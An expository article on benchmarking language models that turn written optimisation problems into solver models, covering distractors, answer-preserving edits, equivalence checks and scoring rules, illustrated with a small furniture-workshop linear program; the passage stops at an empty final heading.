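# Testing whether language models still formulate optimisation problems correctly when the description contains distractors or has been altered

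## From a written problem to a solver's answer

Mathematical optimisation looks for the best plan among all those that a set of limits allows. Planners use it to schedule work, route vehicles and organise healthcare. A program called a solver does the calculation, and for many kinds of problem it is fast and reliable. But somebody must first turn the written description of the problem into an *optimisation model*, which consists of decision variables, an objective and constraints in a form the solver can process. This is skilled work. *OptiMUS* (AhmadiTeshnizi, Gao and Udell, 2024) cites a survey by the solver company Gurobi in which 81% of its users held advanced degrees, about half of them in operations research, the discipline that studies such planning problems.

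Researchers now try to use language models for this translation. A *formulation system* is a language model, alone or with prompts, agents and tools, that turns a written problem into an optimisation model. These systems do well on short, tidy problems, but working documents are rarely tidy. They include background, figures that belong to other decisions, and remarks about people's preferences. A *distractor* is text or data of this kind, which should not change the correct optimisation model. A good score on tidy problems does not show whether a system can cope with distractors or with a reworded or damaged description, so separate tests are needed.

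### The steps on a small example

Suppose a manager writes the following. A workshop earns 40 on each table and 30 on each chair. A table takes 2 hours of labour and a chair takes 1, and 100 hours are available. Each piece of furniture takes 1 unit of wood, and there are 80 units. How many of each should the workshop make to earn the most?

The first step is to separate the *decision variables*, which the workshop can choose, from the *parameters*, which are known and fixed. The decision variables are the number of tables, *x*, and the number of chairs, *y*. The parameters are the earnings, the hours and the wood. The second step is to write the objective, which is to make 40x + 30y as large as possible. The third is to write one constraint for each limit, which gives 2x + y ≤ 100 for labour and x + y ≤ 80 for wood. Two more constraints, x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0, are not in the manager's text because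 people already know that a workshop cannot make a negative number of tables or chairs. AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues list such unstated assumptions among the things that make the task hard for language models.

The fourth step is code. In AMPL, a language for writing optimisation models, the workshop comes out almost exactly as it does on paper:

```
var x >= 0;
var y >= 0;
maximize profit: 40*x + 30*y;
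subject to labour: 2*x + y <= 100;
subject to wood: x + y <= 80;
```

The solver runs this and returns x = 20, y = 60 and a profit of 2,600, which is easy to check by hand. The plans that satisfy every constraint make up the *feasible region*, which here is a four-sided figure. All plans with the same profit lie on a straight line, and as the profit rises this line moves across the figure without turning. The last place it touches the figure must include a corner, so comparing the profit at the four corners is enough to find the maximum.

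| Corner (tables, chairs) | Hours used | Wood used | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (50, 0) | 100 | 50 | 2,000 |
| (0, 80) | 80 | 80 | 2,400 |
| (20, 60) | 100 | 80 | 2,600 |

The profit, 40x + 30y, cannot exceed 2,600. Multiplying the labour constraint by 10 and the wood constraint by 20, then adding the results, gives 40x + 30y ≤ 1,000 + 1,600 = 2,600.

The workshop problem is a *linear program* (LP), an optimisation model whose objective and constraints are all linear, so that no variable is squared or multiplied by another. AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues give the general form. With variables x₁ to xₙ, minimise

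c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ

subject to m constraints of the form

aᵢ₁x₁ + … + aᵢₙxₙ (≤, = or ≥) bᵢ

with a lower and an upper bound on each variable. Maximising a profit is the same as minimising its negative. If some of the variables must be whole numbers, the result is a *mixed-integer linear program* (MILP). Strictly speaking the workshop should be one, since nobody buys two thirds of a table. The distinction makes no difference here because the best LP plan is already in whole numbers, but in general it does. Whole-number variables also express yes-or-no decisions. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OptiBench Meets ReSocratic*, print a problem about six towns that want as few fire stations as possible, with one within 15 minutes' drive of every town. Each variable there says whether to build in a given town.

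Some formulation systems produce all of this in one response, while others split the work into steps. In OptiMUS, built by AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues, one prompt extracts the parameters, a second divides the text into objective and constraints, and a third removes constraints that are redundant, unnecessary or wrong. The third prompt filters out material that does not belong in the optimisation model, and the system needed this filter on ordinary textbook problems. A "manager" agent then passes the work between a formulator, a programmer and an evaluator, which runs the code and reports errors.

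### The benchmarks

Tests of formulation systems use a few published problem collections, which differ in where the numbers appear. In the manager's note above, every figure is in the text. The note could instead have said that each product has a unit profit and needs certain amounts of labour and wood, and left the figures to a separate table. Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Optimization Modeling Meets LLMs*, call the first arrangement concrete modelling and the second abstract modelling, and note that the second is more common in industry, where planners reuse one optimisation model with new data. The difference affects testing because a distractor can be a sentence in the text or a column in the data.

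The tests with distractors and altered descriptions repeatedly use four collections of problems. Xiao and colleagues derived the complexity scores below from the number of variables and constraints in a generated optimisation model. The workshop problem, with two of each, would be at the bottom of the scale.

| Benchmark | Problems | Typical problem | Where the figures are | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
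| NL4Opt | 289 for testing | Short business or science word problem, LP | In the text | 5.59 |
| NLP4LP | 67 at first, later 269 | Textbook scheduling, network or production problem, LP or MILP | In separate data | 5.58 |
| Mamo, easy | about 650 | High-school level | In the text | 7.12 |
| Mamo, complex | about 210 | Undergraduate level, LP or MILP | In the text | 13.35 |
| IndustryOR | 100 | Industrial case, several problem types | In the text, sometimes as tables | 14.06 |

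NL4Opt comes from a 2022 competition at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. *NL4Opt Competition* (Ramamonjison, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes 1,101 problems from six fields. Sales, advertising and investment problems appear in both the training and test sets, while production, transportation and science problems appear only in the development and test sets, to check whether a system can handle a new field. The texts average about 500 characters. Yang and colleagues print a fairly typical problem, in which one process extracts 5 units of metal using 8 units of water and produces 3 units of pollution, and another extracts 9 units of metal using 6 of water and produces 5 of pollution. Water and pollution are capped, and the question is how often to run each process.

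NLP4LP first appeared with OptiMUS, as 54 LPs and 13 MILPs from textbooks and lecture notes. Each problem has a description, a sample data file and the correct optimal value. The descriptions are longer, about 900 characters on average, and contain almost no numbers. In the OptiMUS paper's running example, a factory makes several products that need "different amounts of raw materials, machine time, and labor", and the data file lists the amounts. The later version has 269 problems, which *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026) describes as classical ones such as scheduling, knapsack allocation and production planning. Readers of test results should still check which form of the problems a study used. *NLData2Opt* (Liu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026), for instance, prepared NLP4LP and Mamo problems in two forms, one with the numbers in the text and one with them in tables.

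Mamo dates from 2024. Xiao and colleagues count 652 easy and 211 complex problems in it, while Liu and colleagues count 647 and 210. Its answer key includes the values of the variables as well as the optimal value of the objective. IndustryOR is the most varied of the four collections. According to *Not All Problems Are Best Modeled as MILP* (2026), its 100 problems come from eight industries and cover three levels of difficulty and five problem types, including nonlinear problems. All four collections contain faulty entries, some with wrong reference answers, which makes any score based on them harder to interpret.

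The descriptions in all four are mostly clean. Liu and colleagues' main complaint is that the benchmarks are built on the assumption that the description and data are complete and relevant, and that every parameter comes ready to use. The workshop note is just as clean, since the earnings, the hours per piece, the wood per piece and the two totals all end up in the optimisation model. A formulation system given such a text never has to leave a number out, so it could follow the rule "find a place for every figure" without lowering its score. A high score therefore doesn't show whether the system understands which figures matter or has only learnt to use them all.

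High scores are now common on the easier collections. *COOPA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) excluded NL4Opt, NLP4LP and the easy part of Mamo from its comparison because leading language models already exceeded 80% on them. Scores on the harder collections still differed between systems. The paper's own system reached 76.0% on IndustryOR and 55.9% on the complex Mamo problems with GPT-5.2, the newest OpenAI language model tested, which is no longer current. Some of the shortfall will come from faulty reference answers, so these figures understate the system's ability by an unknown amount.

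### How formulations go wrong

Language models already made formulation errors on unaltered descriptions in early tests. After the NL4Opt competition, Ramamonjison and colleagues gave the test problems to ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and had specialists check the results. It got 92.7% of the objectives and constraints right, more than the winning entry, although the competitors had received some extra information about each problem. The most frequent error was a wrong coefficient in a constraint. The second most frequent was a constraint that the problem does not ask for, called a *spurious constraint* from here on. Because spurious constraints occur even without distractors, a test with distractors has to show that they become more common when the distractor is present.

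Coding mistakes cause fewer failures than mistakes in formulation. Li and colleagues, reviewing several earlier studies, attribute 50 to 70% of failures to incomplete formulations, wrong variables or constraints, and wrong objectives. Those studies mostly used clean problems and older language models. The best evidence on current models, and on problems as they reach a consultant, is in *OR-License* by Wang, Liu and colleagues (October 2026). They collected 31 tasks from paid operations research projects in ten industrial settings, worth 3.68 million dollars in all, and removed identifying details but kept the clients' own requirements, data and ambiguities. Eleven language models worked on each task five times as coding agents, with a simulated client who answered questions about the business but gave no technical help. A hidden program then checked each submitted plan against the client's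 requirements and, if the plan passed, compared its quality with that of the human expert's solution the client had originally accepted.

The language models had more trouble respecting all the limits the client had set than finding a good plan. The share of plans that met the requirements ranged from 45% for Tencent's Hy3 to 88% for xAI's Grok 4.6. Plans that met them were about as good as the expert's, at between 97% and 101% of the expert standard for every model.

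Specialists also went through the agents' working records and sorted every confirmed error by where it began. Wang and colleagues report these shares for seven of the eleven language models:

| Language model | Plans that failed the requirements | Reported share of its errors |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.6% | 42.7% in constraints |
| Hy4 preview | 33.5% | 28.7% in how one period carries over to the next |
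| GLM-5.3-Flash | 37.4% | 25.5% in how one period carries over to the next |
| Grok 4.6 | 11.6% | 69.0% in the objective or the treatment of uncertainty |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 25.8% | 70.5% in the objective or the treatment of uncertainty |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.5% | 33.3% in implementation and delivery |
| Hy3 | 54.8% | 33.1% in implementation and delivery |

The last column shows shares of the errors each language model made, not how often it made them. Grok 4.6, for example, has one of the highest shares in the table but the fewest failed plans. One piece of work can contain several errors. The study also combines objectives with uncertainty, so there is no separate figure for wrong objectives. Implementation was the largest category of error for only two of the eleven language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Hy3. For the other nine, the largest category was some part of the formulation.

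The agents also asked between 87% and 98% of their questions to the client, depending on the language model, before writing any solver code, so an early misreading tends to stay in place. Yet some later questions were more productive. For Hy4 preview, about 71% of the questions asked while it was still checking a complete plan led to a confirmed fix, whereas no language model exceeded 37% for questions asked at the outset.

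OR-License has two limits as evidence about distractors. With 31 tasks, each task moves a language model's score by about three points, so small gaps between closely ranked models mean little. More importantly, the clients' material was messy in many ways at once, and nobody ran the same tasks with the irrelevant parts removed. The study shows that current systems misformulate realistic problems, but not how much of that is due to irrelevant text or data.

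### Why the solver does not catch the error

A solver receives only the optimisation model, not the manager's note. When it reports an optimal solution, it guarantees that no plan within the model's constraints scores better on the model's objective, even if those constraints are wrong.

Suppose a formulation system swaps the two labour figures and writes x + 2y ≤ 100. The solver returns 80 tables, no chairs and a profit of 3,200, and reports the plan as optimal. In the real workshop those tables would take 160 hours and only 100 are available, so the plan fails as soon as somebody tries to carry it out. Now suppose the system instead adds a spurious constraint, y ≤ 50. The solver returns 25 tables and 50 chairs for a profit of 2,500, and again reports the plan as optimal. This error is harder to notice because the workshop can carry out the plan, and doing so won't reveal that it earns 100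 less than the best one.

Some mistakes show up when the code is run. Code with a syntax error fails, and if constraints contradict each other, the solver reports that no feasible plan exists. If both the labour and the wood constraint were missing, profit could grow without limit and the solver would report an unbounded problem, which AhmadiTeshnizi and colleagues mention as a hint that a constraint is missing. But these signals depend only on the optimisation model, so they can't show whether it matches the written description. In the OptiMUS experiments with GPT-4, 85.6% of the NL4Opt problems ended in code that ran and 78.8% in the correct answer, so for nearly 7% of the problems the code ran but gave a wrong answer.

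Li and colleagues describe an example in which the language model's first attempt got every constraint right but the objective wrong. Five workers are to staff the five stations of an assembly line, each worker is faster at some stations than at others, and the task is to maximise the capacity of the line. The model correctly gave each worker one station and each station one worker, but for the objective it added up the five working speeds. A line moves only as fast as its slowest station, so the sum does not measure its capacity. Solving this version gives 28.0, while the correct answer is 5.0 pieces a minute. The system also had to quote the sentence on which it had based each element, and it quoted the right one for the objective, so it had found the relevant words but misread them.

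The system, COOPA, corrected the error by checking its drafts against the original description. It drafts three optimisation models in turn and has the language model score each one from 0 to 100 on its parameters, variables, objective and constraints. It then keeps the draft whose lowest score is highest. Here the first draft got 30 for its objective, with a comment that the slowest station sets the pace, and the third draft was correct. Across their experiments, Li and colleagues count 181 cases in which choosing a later draft over the first one helped and 95 in which it did harm.

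## Altering a description without changing its correct answer

A test with distractors compares how a system formulates an original problem and an altered version that calls for the same optimisation model. An *answer-preserving edit* leaves the correct feasible region and objective unchanged, apart from names. Testers can easily change the correct answer without noticing. The test then counts correct formulations as failures, which makes the system look more fragile than it is.

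### Writing a variant

The tester can produce a variant in five steps.

1. Write out the reference optimisation model for the original text in full, and solve it. A benchmark's answer key is not enough, because some keys are wrong and because nobody can compare feasible regions using only an optimal value.
2. Choose one kind of edit.
3. Write the edit. If it contains figures, pick them so that misusing them would change the optimal value.
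4. Check that the reference optimisation model is still correct for the altered text.
5. Keep the original as a control, and run the system on both versions with the same prompts, settings and number of attempts.

Pellegrino and Mauro (2025), in *When Words Change the Model*, show why the second step matters. They worked on constraint programming, a related way of stating planning problems, and rewrote ten published problems plus Sudoku. They first gave each problem a new setting, then added a distractor to that version, so the distractor's effect has to be measured against the version with the new setting, not the original. In a problem about undercover shoppers who visit shop workers, the first rewrite turned the workers into law enforcement officers and also removed some redundant figures. All three language models then left out a constraint. Pellegrino and Mauro suspect that the missing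 figures caused this, but the cause is uncertain because the setting changed at the same time.

In the third step, the tester should choose figures that change the optimal value if the system misreads them. Suppose the tester adds "Last year the workshop sold 70 chairs" to the workshop problem, and the system misreads this as a limit and writes y ≤ 70. The best plan has 60 chairs, so the solver still returns 2,600. *Answer matching*, which scores a formulation by comparing the solver's optimal value with the reference value, counts this as correct. If the sentence had said 50 chairs, the same misreading would have given 2,500, which doesn't match the reference value. Before using a figure, the tester should put it wherever a careless reader might put it and solve again to check that the optimal value changes.

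One sentence of each kind also covers few of the ways to write it. Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, used templates to generate variants of maths, finance and engineering word problems, changing the names, numbers and context but not the reasoning. Accuracy fell up to five times further when they searched for difficult variants than when they drew variants at random. They tested fairly small or old language models (Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4) and no optimisation problems, so the factor of five may not carry over. But choosing variants randomly or casually can probably understate the drop in accuracy on optimisation problems too, so testers should write several sentences of each kind and report how they chose them.

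### The kinds of edit

| Kind of edit | Example for the workshop | Likely misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant text without numbers | "The workshop stands beside a canal." | None in particular |
| Irrelevant text with numbers | "The building dates from 1962 and has 14 windows." | Treating 14 as a limit |
| Nearly relevant figure | "Last season each chair earned 45." | Using 45 instead of 30 |
| Word that suggests another objective | "Its slogan is 'maximum comfort at minimum cost'." | Minimising a cost |
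| New setting | "A bakery earns 40 on each tray of cakes and 30 on each tray of rolls…" | Losing a constraint in the new story |
| Paraphrase | "Of the 100 hours of labour, every table uses up 2 and every chair 1." | Misreading a coefficient |

The first four rows are distractors. Last season's earnings and the slogan are also *misleading sentences*, meaning distractors worded to resemble an objective, a constraint or a parameter. A tester who uses all four can separate several causes of failure. The canal adds only length, so a fall in accuracy there suggests that length or general confusion is the cause. A further fall with the windows suggests a problem with stray numbers, and a further fall with last season's earnings suggests a problem with the resemblance. Resemblance is worth testing separately because Liu and colleagues saw little effect from irrelevant data until they added columns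 closer in meaning to the real ones.

Whether a sentence is a distractor depends on the rest of the text. A system that uses last season's figure of 45 will recommend 80 chairs and report a profit of 3,600, although that plan earns only 2,400. Using 45 is an error only because the text also gives the current figure of 30. Without that, last season's figure would be the best estimate available. In some of the tasks that Liu and colleagues built, a parameter is missing and the language model has to forecast it from past values.

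New settings need care because people bring unstated assumptions to them. Trays of cakes are countable, as tables are, but if the workshop became a paint factory, its products would be measured in litres and nothing would require whole numbers. Comparing optimal values would not reveal the change, because the workshop's optimal value is the same with or without that requirement. Pellegrino and Mauro turned Sudoku into a puzzle about placing queens with different garments on a board. Chess queens attack along diagonals and Sudoku has no such rule, so they had to warn in the text that the game has "different rules".

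Other edits change the right answer and need a new reference:

- **A real extra constraint.** "The showroom has room for only 50 chairs" looks much like the sentence about last year's sales, but here a correct system must write y ≤ 50, which would be a spurious constraint for the original text.
- **A false figure.** If somebody types 10 hours of labour instead of 100, a faithful formulation yields 10 chairs and a profit of 300. The tester has to decide beforehand whether to reward the faithful translation or a query about the figure.
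- **An omitted fact.** Without the sentence about wood, the solver recommends 100 chairs for 3,000, and the workshop has wood for 80.

These edits test other abilities, such as reading a new condition or noticing an error. If a tester pools them with distractors, the combined accuracy has no clear meaning, because ignoring the added sentence is right in some cases and wrong in others.

A fixed cost is a case in between, because it changes the best value but not the best plan. Adding "The workshop also pays 500 in rent, whatever it makes" leaves the best plan at 20 tables and 60 chairs but lowers the profit to 2,100. *OPT-Engine* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) makes edits of this type deliberately, for example by telling a delivery driver to travel an extra 10 kilometres on any route. If one system subtracts the rent and another leaves it out, both give the workshop the right plan, but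 matching answers against a single value fails one of them. The tester should either state in the description whether rent counts or compare plans as well as values.

### What counts as the same answer

Let F be the feasible region of the reference optimisation model and f its objective, and let F′ and f′ be those of the correct optimisation model for the altered text. The edit is answer-preserving if there is a renaming r, which pairs each variable in the first with one variable of the same type in the second, such that

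- a plan x is in F exactly when r(x) is in F′, and
- f′(r(x)) = f(x) for every plan x in F,

and both objectives are maximised or both minimised. For the bakery, r turns tables into trays of cakes and chairs into trays of rolls.

Under this condition, every feasible plan has a counterpart with the same value, so the two optimal values must be equal. A tester who finds different optimal values can therefore reject the edit at once, but equal values do not prove that the condition holds.

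Adding "The warehouse can hold at most 70 chairs" changes the problem even though the optimal value stays at 2,600, so a tester could mistake it for a harmless addition. The new constraint, y ≤ 70, cuts off the corner of the feasible region where the workshop makes 80 chairs and no tables. With other data, the optimal values can differ. If chairs earned 45, the original workshop would make 80 of them for 3,600, while the workshop with the warehouse limit would make 10 tables and 70 chairs for 3,550. *FLARE* (2026) points out that people mean to reuse a formulation on new data, so agreement on one set of figures proves little.

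Some published definitions of equivalence are too loose for this purpose. *SOVER* (2026) also says that equal optimal values are not enough, and calls two formulations equivalent if some mapping carries the best plans of one onto the best plans of the other. This suits comparisons of different ways of writing one problem, since a profit in cents should count as equivalent to the same profit in euros. EquivaMap, a checker that *FLARE* describes, has a language model propose a mapping, then tests on a solved instance whether the mapping turns a best plan of one formulation into a best plan of the other. The warehouse sentence passes both tests because 20 tables and 60 chairs is the only best plan with or without it.

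The strict condition allows an edit to add a constraint if the feasible region stays the same. "The workshop can make at most 50 tables" adds the constraint x ≤ 50 but leaves the region unchanged. Halving the labour constraint gives x + y/2 ≤ 50, and since y cannot be negative, x ≤ 50 already follows. With 120 hours of labour it would no longer follow, and the sentence would rule out plans with more than 50 and up to 60 tables. If the figures are in a separate data table that planners will update, the edit has to preserve the feasible region for every set of figures the data table might hold.

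*ModelEquivBench* (Zhu and Xu, 2026) automates this comparison for linear optimisation models. Its program searches for a way to match the variables, then reports whether the second feasible region is equal to the first, larger, smaller, or none of these. For the warehouse, it would report a smaller region and could give 80 chairs and no tables as proof. When one region lies inside the other, the program proves it by multiplying and adding constraints, as in the calculation for 50 tables. It separately records whether the objectives rank plans the same way and whether the optimal values are equal, so it would show that the rent example changes the optimal value but keeps the ranking.

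In problems with yes-or-no variables, the program can confirm that two feasible regions match under some renaming, but it never concludes that no renaming would make them match. Simpler comparisons of structure can wrongly report that matching regions differ. One such method rejected 25 formulations by GPT-5.4 whose feasible regions Zhu and Xu could prove equal to the reference.

All these tools compare one optimisation model with another. To use them on an edit, someone must first formulate the altered text correctly. That requires knowing whether the added sentence belongs in the formulation, which is what the tester is trying to find out.

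### Two published validity checks

For NLData2Opt, Liu and colleagues used language models to alter NLP4LP and Mamo problems, and required each alteration to preserve the feasible region and the optimal solution. Their formal criterion, however, requires only that the optimal value stay the same. They state that this guarantees an unchanged solution, but the warehouse sentence shows that the problem can still change. They therefore also used language-model reviewers.

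A reviewer makes different checks for different alterations. When the numbers have been moved into tables, it confirms that the tables contain every value needed, which would catch a missing column but not an extra column that a careful analyst would use. When one figure has been replaced with several that must be combined, it compares the two texts and confirms that the feasible region and optimal solution are the same. One example given to the language model that writes these alterations changes lunch for "at least 300 students" to lunch for at least 150 boys and 150 girls. This is harmless if all the lunches are alike, but if the problem has separate variables for boys' and girls' lunches, the change rules out combinations that the original allows, such as 200 of one and 100 of the other.

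The reference formulations have a related weakness. Language models wrote them, and when the result was wrong, the repair prompts included the expected optimal value. A model can then aim for that value and reach it with incorrect constraints. One of the prompts lets the model answer that the expected value is probably wrong, which helps with bad answer keys. But the check on the finished formulation still relies on the optimal value and on language-model reviewers.

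Liu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about how far such reviewers can be trusted. They graded 108 formulations by hand, using the same instructions they had given to GPT-4o-mini, and the rank correlation between the two sets of grades was 0.39, where 1 would be perfect agreement. GPT-4o-mini was scoring outputs rather than approving edits, and newer language models may do better. But both tasks require comparing constraints, and Liu and colleagues caution that automatic validation can miss errors.

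Chen and colleagues created each problem before its description. A program generated the figures for one of ten standard problem types, and a solver computed the optimal value from them. A template turned the figures into a plain description, which a language model then rewrote in a new setting, with instructions to keep every number and constraint. The reference answer therefore doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the text, which is an advantage over starting from a benchmark with faulty answers.

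Chen and colleagues validate the rewrite with a language model acting as judge and a rule-based verifier. The judge's prompt covers the decision variables, the constraints, and whether the objective is a maximum or a minimum, but does not mention the objective's coefficients. If the rewrite swapped the coefficients, giving 30 to cakes and 40 to rolls, the optimal value would rise from 2,600 to 3,200, and a judge following the prompt literally could miss the error. A rule that only checks whether the same numbers appear in both texts could miss it too. Chen and colleagues say the verifier is meant to check numbers and structure, but they do not give its rules, so it is unclear whether it would catch the swap.

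If a rewrite fails, the system tries again until one passes. This keeps difficult problems in the benchmark but can make their variants less reliable. Suppose only 30% of a problem's rewrites are faithful, and the judge accepts all of those and a fifth of the others. Out of 100 rewrites it accepts 30 good ones and 14 bad ones, so the variant that ends up in the benchmark has about a 32% chance of being wrong. If 90% of rewrites were faithful, that chance would be about 2%. Testers who use such a loop should record the number of attempts for each problem and inspect the variants that needed many.

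For paraphrases and new settings, Chen and colleagues' approach is the safer of the two, because every number should remain in the description and a program can check that. The approach does not extend to distractors with figures, because the tester adds a number on purpose and has to show that it is irrelevant to the problem. For these distractors, both approaches rely on a language model's judgement, which creates a bias. If the judging model mistakes a distractor for part of the problem, it will classify the altered problem as different and reject it. The remaining distractors are those that language models easily ignore, so a test built from them will overstate how robust the systems are.

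### Sentences that careful analysts read differently

Some sentences have no settled correct treatment. Suppose the workshop's manager adds, "Ideally, production should be evenly spread between tables and chairs." The question at the end still asks only how to earn the most. An analyst could do several things with the preference, here with production in whole pieces:

| Treatment | Tables and chairs | Earnings |
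|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 20 and 60 | 2,600 |
| Use it only to choose between equally profitable plans | 20 and 60 | 2,600 |
| Require equal numbers | 33 and 33 | 2,310 |
| Deduct 5 from the objective for each piece of difference | 20 and 60 | 2,600 |
| Deduct 10 from the objective for each piece of difference | 33 and 34 | 2,340 |

The result changes when the deduction passes about 6.7, because each table beyond 20 reduces the workshop's earnings by 20 and narrows the gap by three pieces. The text doesn't specify how much an even spread is worth to the manager, so an analyst with access to the manager would ask.

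Sentences like this occur in published tests as distractors. Pellegrino and Mauro used "Ideally, visits should be evenly spaced among agents" and counted a constraint for it as an error because the problem's objective did not repeat the wish. This has some merit, since a client who wanted two goals could have named both in the question, and a system that turns every passing remark into a hard constraint will produce bad plans. But people normally use "ideally" to express a goal they would trade against others, and clients rarely state every goal twice. Pellegrino and Mauro acknowledge that they cannot guarantee that their reworded problems are equivalent to the originals.

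Treating equal numbers as a requirement is the hardest choice to defend, since the manager said "ideally" and the requirement costs 290. But a system that applies a modest deduction and says so, or that asks how much the preference is worth, has not been meaningfully distracted, and scoring it as a failure penalises what a client would want from a consultant.

The tester can remove the ambiguity by adding "but for this plan only earnings matter". The correct answer then clearly stays the same, but the problem is also easier because the system no longer has to work out what to ignore. It is therefore useful to keep some descriptions with unresolved preferences in a separate group, excluded from the main accuracy figure. Each should have several acceptable optimisation models, and systems should get credit for stating an assumption or asking a question.

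### A control with human modellers

People who write distractors know which details are irrelevant, so they are badly placed to judge how the text reads to others. A better check is to have people trained in optimisation formulate the altered problem without having seen the original. Each person should receive a mixture of original and altered problems, but never both versions of the same one, and no hint about which sentences were added. They should also be free to respond with a question they would ask the client instead of a formulation.

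The tester then compares the modellers' optimisation models with the reference under the strict condition, not just by optimal value. If a modeller includes the added sentence in their model and can defend the choice, the variant belongs with the ambiguous ones. If modellers also disagree with the reference on the original text, the source problem is probably faulty. Modellers will also make simple mistakes, so the tester should ask them about each disagreement before reclassifying any variant or source problem.

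Asking a few people about each sentence is not enough on its own to show whether it is a distractor. If 30% of competent analysts would model a certain preference, three modellers will all ignore it about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34), and the tester will wrongly take it for a distractor. Five modellers would still all ignore it 17% of the time. It helps to check each kind of edit as a whole too. If modellers find no defensible disagreement in a random sample of 30 variants of one kind, the tester can be 95% confident that they would find one in fewer than 10% of all variants of that kind.

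Human checking is expensive. Liu and colleagues judged full human evaluation of system outputs far too expensive for NLData2Opt, which has nine versions of every problem. Checking a sample of the texts is a much smaller job, though, and the tester does it only once, however many systems are tested later. The check also provides a human baseline. If modellers make more mistakes on the altered texts than on the originals, language models lose some of their accuracy on the altered texts because they are harder for anyone to read.

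## Measuring how much accuracy is lost

Once the variants have passed these checks, the tester runs the system on both versions of each problem and scores the results. The measured loss depends partly on which score is used. Three mistakes illustrate this. Two are the misread sales figures from earlier, which led to the spurious constraints y ≤ 70 and y ≤ 50. In the third, the system reads "Last season each table earned 35" and uses 35 instead of 40 in the objective.

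| Formulation | Tables, chairs | Profit the solver reports | What the plan really earns | Answer matching | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20, 60 | 2,600 | 2,600 | Pass | 1.00 |
| Adds y ≤ 70 | 20, 60 | 2,600 | 2,600 | Pass | 1.00 |
| Adds y ≤ 50 | 25, 50 | 2,500 | 2,500 | Fail | 0.96 |
| Uses 35 for tables | 20, 60 | 2,500 | 2,600 | Fail | 0.96 |

The limit of 50 chairs and the wrong earnings figure both reduce the reported profit to 2,500, so they get the same scores. But the limit reduces the workshop's actual profit by 100, while the wrong figure still leads to the best plan.

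### Scores based on the optimal value

Answer matching needs a tolerance, because solvers and answer keys round their figures. If O is the optimal value of the generated formulation and A is the reference value, Chen and colleagues accept the formulation when

|O − A| / (|A| + 10⁻⁶) < 10⁻³

The 10⁻⁶ only prevents division by zero. For the workshop, any profit between about 2,597.4 and 2,602.6 passes.

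Other studies use stricter tolerances. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *OptiMind*, divide the difference by |A| + 1 and require the result to be at most 10⁻⁶. *Automated Optimization Modeling via a Localizable Error-Driven Perspective* (2026) requires an absolute difference below 10⁻⁶, and accepts the optimum with or without whole-number variables. Accepting either optimum allows for sloppy answer keys, but the score then cannot detect when a model drops a whole-number requirement.

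A tolerance can hide a loss of accuracy by being too loose or too strict. If the yearly cost is 50 million, Chen and colleagues' rule allows an error of 50,000, so a formulation that omits a 40,000 warehouse fee passes. Under either of the strict rules, every correct formulation fails if the answer key rounds 2,333.333… to 2,333.33. The system is then marked wrong on both versions of the problem, so a distractor cannot lower its score.

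Liu and colleagues give partial credit instead. Their execution score is

max(0, 1 − |O − A| / |A|)

with a score of 0 if the code does not run. When A is 0, the score is 1 if O is also 0, and 0 otherwise. The limit of 50 chairs therefore earns 1 − 100/2,600 ≈ 0.96.

An average of such scores is hard to interpret because very different failures can lower it equally. It would fall by 4 points if a distractor caused an error like the 50-chair limit in all 100 problems, or if the code stopped running for four problems and the other 96 were perfect. Under answer matching, the losses would be 100 points and 4 points respectively. Partial credit also rewards impossible plans, such as the one produced by the swapped labour figures from earlier, which still earns 0.77 with its reported profit of 3,200. Small errors with large consequences matter even more when somebody plants text deliberately.

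Testers can avoid much of this by scoring the plan as well. They put the returned numbers of tables and chairs into the reference optimisation model, check every constraint, and calculate the profit with the reference objective. The OR-License study scored its consulting tasks in a similar way. Scoring the plan distinguishes the 50-chair limit, whose plan earns 2,500, from the wrong earnings figure, whose plan earns 2,600. It also works for problems with several best plans, because the tester does not compare the variables with one recorded solution. It cannot detect the limit of 70 chairs, because the plan and the profit are both still correct.

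### Wrong formulations that pass

In *Peering Inside the Black Box*, Refai and Ahmed (2025) gave a language model a problem about assigning aircraft to routes. The model's formulation had only two of the four required constraints but still returned the exact optimal value. *OptArgus* (2026) lists other errors that can leave the optimal value unchanged, such as weakening "exactly two" to "at most two" or leaving out a cost that happens to be zero in the test data.

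*Automated Reformulation of Robust Optimization via Memory-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence of how often answer matching passes wrong formulations. Three operations research experts checked 128 formulations of problems in which a plan must work despite uncertain figures, half from a plain language model and half from the paper's own system. Answer matching passed 58 of the plain model's 64 formulations, but the experts found 3 of those 58 to be wrong. It passed 62 of the other system's 64, and the experts found none of those to be wrong. The numbers are small, but the experts' judgements widened the gap between the systems from 6.3 to 10.9 percentage points.

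Distractors may make false passes more common, because a limit based on an irrelevant figure often still allows the best plan, as the limit of 70 chairs does. The tester can expose many such limits by solving both the generated formulation and the reference with several sets of figures, as higher earnings on chairs exposed the warehouse limit earlier. The tester must be able to replace the figures in the generated formulation, so this works best when the system keeps the data separate.

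Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, change the figures and check for facts that hold for every correct formulation, so they need no reference answer. For example, giving the workshop more labour can never reduce its best profit. Another check swaps all of one product's figures with another's, which should leave the best profit unchanged. This swap reveals the error with the 50-chair limit, where the profit rises from 2,500 to 2,600, but not with the 70-chair limit, where the profit is 2,600 both times.

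Li and Hai planted errors in 326 reference formulations based on NL4Opt. When the error left the optimal value unchanged, their checks caught 40.4% of the faulty formulations, and they raised no false alarms on the correct ones. The results were weaker on formulations written by language models, because a language model also had to label each figure in the text as a capacity, a cost and so on. When these formulations had the right optimal value but failed a check, only 23.2% of the alarms came from real defects. Distractors could make the labelling even less reliable, since the model might label last year's sales of 50 chairs as a capacity.

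### Scores based on the formulation itself

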